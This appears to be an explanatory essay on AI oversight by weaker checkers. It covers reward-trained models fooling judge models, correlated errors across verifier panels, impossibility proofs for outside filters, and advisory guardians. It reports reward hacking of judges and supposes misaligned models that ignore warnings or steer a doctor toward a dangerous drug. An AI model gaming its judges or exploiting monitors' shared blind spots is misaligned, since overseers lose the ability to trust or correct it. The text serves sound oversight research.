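The checker's own accuracy may matter more than the gap in ability between it and the model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them for answers that a judge model accepted. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, more accurate judges ended up less deeply fooled. In two planned comparisons, the model whose judge had the larger advantage over it fooled that judge sooner, by a factor of about 3.5 in one and 1.9 in the other. This contradicts the idea that the size of the advantage alone determines how soon a judge is fooled, but 12 combinations were too few to formally separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from that of its advantage.

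The experiment also shows that a stronger judge can fail. The best judge had about 5 times as many parameters as one of the models it judged and about 15 times as many as the other. It accepted 16 to 22 percent of their wrong answers before training and 47 to 54 percent late in training. One answer it accepted was right at every step except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

Some checkers miss things that they are able to detect. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine language models averaged 60.9 percent accuracy at detecting a simple mismatch that a 20-line program could find every time. When told what to compare, they scored 99.7 to 100 percent. The study found no link between a model's capability and its shortfall without that instruction, but it leaves 16.2 points of the shortfall unexplained, so capability may still account for part of it. Precise instructions are an easy improvement,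 but the designer can write them only by already knowing what the harm looks like.

### Combining many weak checkers

If one weak checker is not enough, a designer can combine several. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system called Weaver, which works as follows:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, writes 100 answers to each question.
2. Thirty-three reward models and language-model judges, none larger than 72 billion parameters, score every answer.
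3. Weaver turns the scores into yes-or-no votes and discards the least useful checkers.
4. It estimates each remaining checker's accuracy and gives the more accurate ones more weight.
5. It returns the answer that is most likely to be correct.

The weights matter because the checkers differ greatly in quality. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) observes that scores can be accurate on average and still be useless. If 1 percent of outputs are harmful, a checker that scores every output at 1 percent is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones.

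Weaver estimates the checkers' accuracy mostly from how often they agree. If two checkers err independently and each is right 90 percent of the time, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of answers. If each is right 60 percent of the time, they agree on 52 percent. Weaver uses only a few labelled questions to estimate how often the generator is right, then calculates the checkers' accuracies from their rates of agreement.

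| Method | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect checker | 91.9% |

Weaver achieves 82 percent of the improvement a perfect checker would. About two thirds of its remaining errors must come from questions where none of the 100 answers was right. Weaver always returns an answer, but a safety filter could abstain on such questions.

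Running 33 checkers on 100 answers takes a lot of computation. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore distilled Weaver into a 400-million-parameter model, which kept about 98 percent of its performance and reduced the computation for checking by up to 99.97 percent. So weak checkers can be very useful for choosing good answers. But we can infer little from an average accuracy of 87.7 percent about harm that must happen less than once in 100,000 requests. The gains also shrank as Weaver added checkers with similar biases on hard questions.

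### Mistakes that models share

Weaver's calculation assumes that checkers make independent errors. If two checkers always made the same mistakes, they would agree on everything, and their calculated accuracy would be perfect.

Let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates of two checkers, and ρ the correlation between their misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of harmful outputs, or in their study false claims, that both accept:

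m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If each checker misses 10 percent and the errors are independent, both miss 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.26, both miss 3.3 percent.

Correlation between two checkers' misses matters far more when misses are rare. Two independent checkers that each miss 1 in 1,000 harmful outputs would both miss about one in a million. If their misses had a correlation of 0.26, they would both miss about 261 in a million, so a designer who multiplies two low miss rates could underestimate the joint rate by a factor of hundreds. The correlations below come from tests with frequent errors and may not carry over to rare ones.

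Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models from five families judge the same true and false claims. When the models answered in text, both models in a pair accepted the same 13.3 percent of the false claims on average. Linear probes on the models' activations reduced this to 9.1 percent, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers.

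Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between probes of one type from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced shared misses only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, shared misses rose slightly. An earlier study, *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that models check answers from other families more effectively. The two results are compatible because Gorbett and colleagues compared two judges of fixed claims, while the earlier study had one model check another's answers. A checker from another family is still a sensible choice, but its accuracy needs testing too.

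Judges' errors are often correlated, so a large panel provides fewer independent votes than it has judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes, with an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

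A blind spot shared by all checkers remains even when every checker must accept an output. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each error its own chance of being accepted. Suppose all checkers accept the same 10 percent of harmful outputs, and each independently accepts 10 percent of the rest. One checker then misses 19 percent of harmful outputs, two miss 10.9 percent and three miss 10.1 percent. Adding more checkers cannot reduce the miss rate below 10 percent. The size of the blind spot depends on the generator, so the paper concludes that testers must measure it on the generator's own errors.

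A checker and the model it checks may make more of the same mistakes as both improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were both accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. A checker related to the untrusted model may therefore approve the errors it is supposed to catch.

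Asking two strong models to advise a weaker judge has the same problem. The formal setup in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes that the judge almost always accepts an answer that both advisers agree on. If both advisers make the same mistake, the judge will probably accept it.

Some shared mistakes are detectable without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two checkers both accept both claims, they share an error. A hospital could do the same with "this dose is safe for this patient" and its opposite. The test misses checkers that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the test detected 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in written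 answers, depending on the dataset.

### A limit on outside filters

Ball and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models have harmful prompts that no outside filter can tell from harmless ones if the filter runs significantly faster than the model. They also prove that some models have harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones, even if the filter uses more computation than the model. A filter is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

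"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" concludes that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. The argument poses a dilemma for developers who want a trusted filter around an untrusted model. A filter much weaker than the model can be fooled. If they had a trusted filter as powerful as the model, they could use it for the work itself and would not need the untrusted model. They would also have to explain how they had aligned the filter.

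Ball and colleagues apply this to Bengio and colleagues' proposal to guard AI agents with a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without pursuing goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues reply that it is then unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system.

The theorems reported in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) show that there exist models that defeat outside filters, but leave open whether any particular commercial model is one of them. The article presents the result more broadly, as applying to every filter-based system.

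### Replies to the dilemma

Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs may behave in a contrived way, but answer that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum network that stole more than $60 million. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, add that the output theorem changes the standard of harm as well as the model, and requires that the filter be unable to compute this standard. The theorem therefore has little relevance to honest mistakes, such as a forgotten kidney problem. It is more relevant to a model from a supplier who may have tampered with it, or to a very capable model with a harmful goal of its own.

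Villa and colleagues also prove that if a "creative" model meets one standard, such as usefulness, and a "boring" filter reliably enforces another, such as harmlessness, the two together meet both. This supports dividing the work between a model and a filter, but it assumes that the filter is reliable, which is the point in dispute. They accept that the filter may need to be about as complex as the model.

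The theorems also don't rule out a weaker checker for tasks that are easy to check. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build if it is easy to determine whether an output is harmful. This applies to verifying a formal proof or checking whether a dose exceeds a fixed limit, but not to judging the business plan.

For the same reason, the second half of the dilemma is too strong. A trusted filter may match the untrusted model at checking work and still be much worse at producing it. Lean is an extreme example, since it can check proofs but people would still use a strong model to find them. Ball and colleagues' objection holds for tasks where recognising harm takes nearly all the ability needed to do the work.

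A designer can also make a task easier to check by asking the untrusted model for work the checker can understand, such as simpler programs or plans with each step explained. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes related methods in which models compete, as in a debate, to bring out information that a weaker judge would miss. The system could also reject any work the checker cannot follow, which should help with mistakes but would make the system somewhat less useful. The theorem would still apply, because the harmful outputs in its proof look just like ordinary ones that the checker would accept.

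Restricting the form of the input is safer. The prompt theorem assumes many possible harmless prompts, so it does not apply to a system that accepts only a short fixed list of requests, though few users would want such a narrow system.

Consensus sampling and other methods based on a trusted model's probabilities avoid the first half of the dilemma, because they limit harm without having to recognise it. They still face a version of the second half, because they withhold most outputs that only the untrusted model would have written.

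### Guardians that advise instead of blocking

A weak checker could also leave the decision to the stronger model. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a guardian model that labels each request harmful or harmless and briefly explains why. If it flags a request, the system adds the explanation to the start of the request, and the strong model then decides how to answer. For a question about a patient with failing kidneys, the advice might be to check that each drug is safe for this patient.

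The guardian's designers built it to avoid needless refusals. In their tests, it missed 14 percent of harmful requests and raised false alarms on 5 percent of harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, an existing classifier, missed only 4 percent but raised false alarms on 43 percent of harmless requests. The guardian used less than 5 percent as much computation as the main model and added 2 to 10 percent to the response time.

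A false alarm does less harm when the guardian only gives advice, because the strong model can still identify the request as harmless and answer it. Under the earlier threshold formula, the guardian can therefore raise concerns at a much lower level of suspicion than a classifier that blocks requests.

All of this assumes that the model cooperates. If the strong model follows a fraction c of the warnings, the guardian prevents at most (1 − 0.14) × c of the harm from dangerous requests. For a well-meaning model, c might be close to 1, but a model that intends harm can ignore every warning, in which case c is zero and the guardian prevents nothing. This guardian also reads only the request, so it can't detect that a misaligned model plans to do harm in its answer to an innocent question. Advice is therefore a reasonable addition to a model that developers already trust to try to behave well,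 but if the model is untrusted, some other part of the system must be able to block its output.

*LLM Wardens* (2026) describes a guardian that advises the person, so it does not need the strong model's cooperation. The warden is a language model that follows a conversation between a person and a possibly misaligned AI. After each turn, it either sends the person a private message or stays silent. It never communicates with the other AI and cannot block its messages. A warden could warn the doctor about a dangerous drug even if the strong model was steering the doctor toward prescribing it. The protection depends on the warden detecting the danger, and on the doctor believing a weaker model over a stronger and perhaps more persuasive one.
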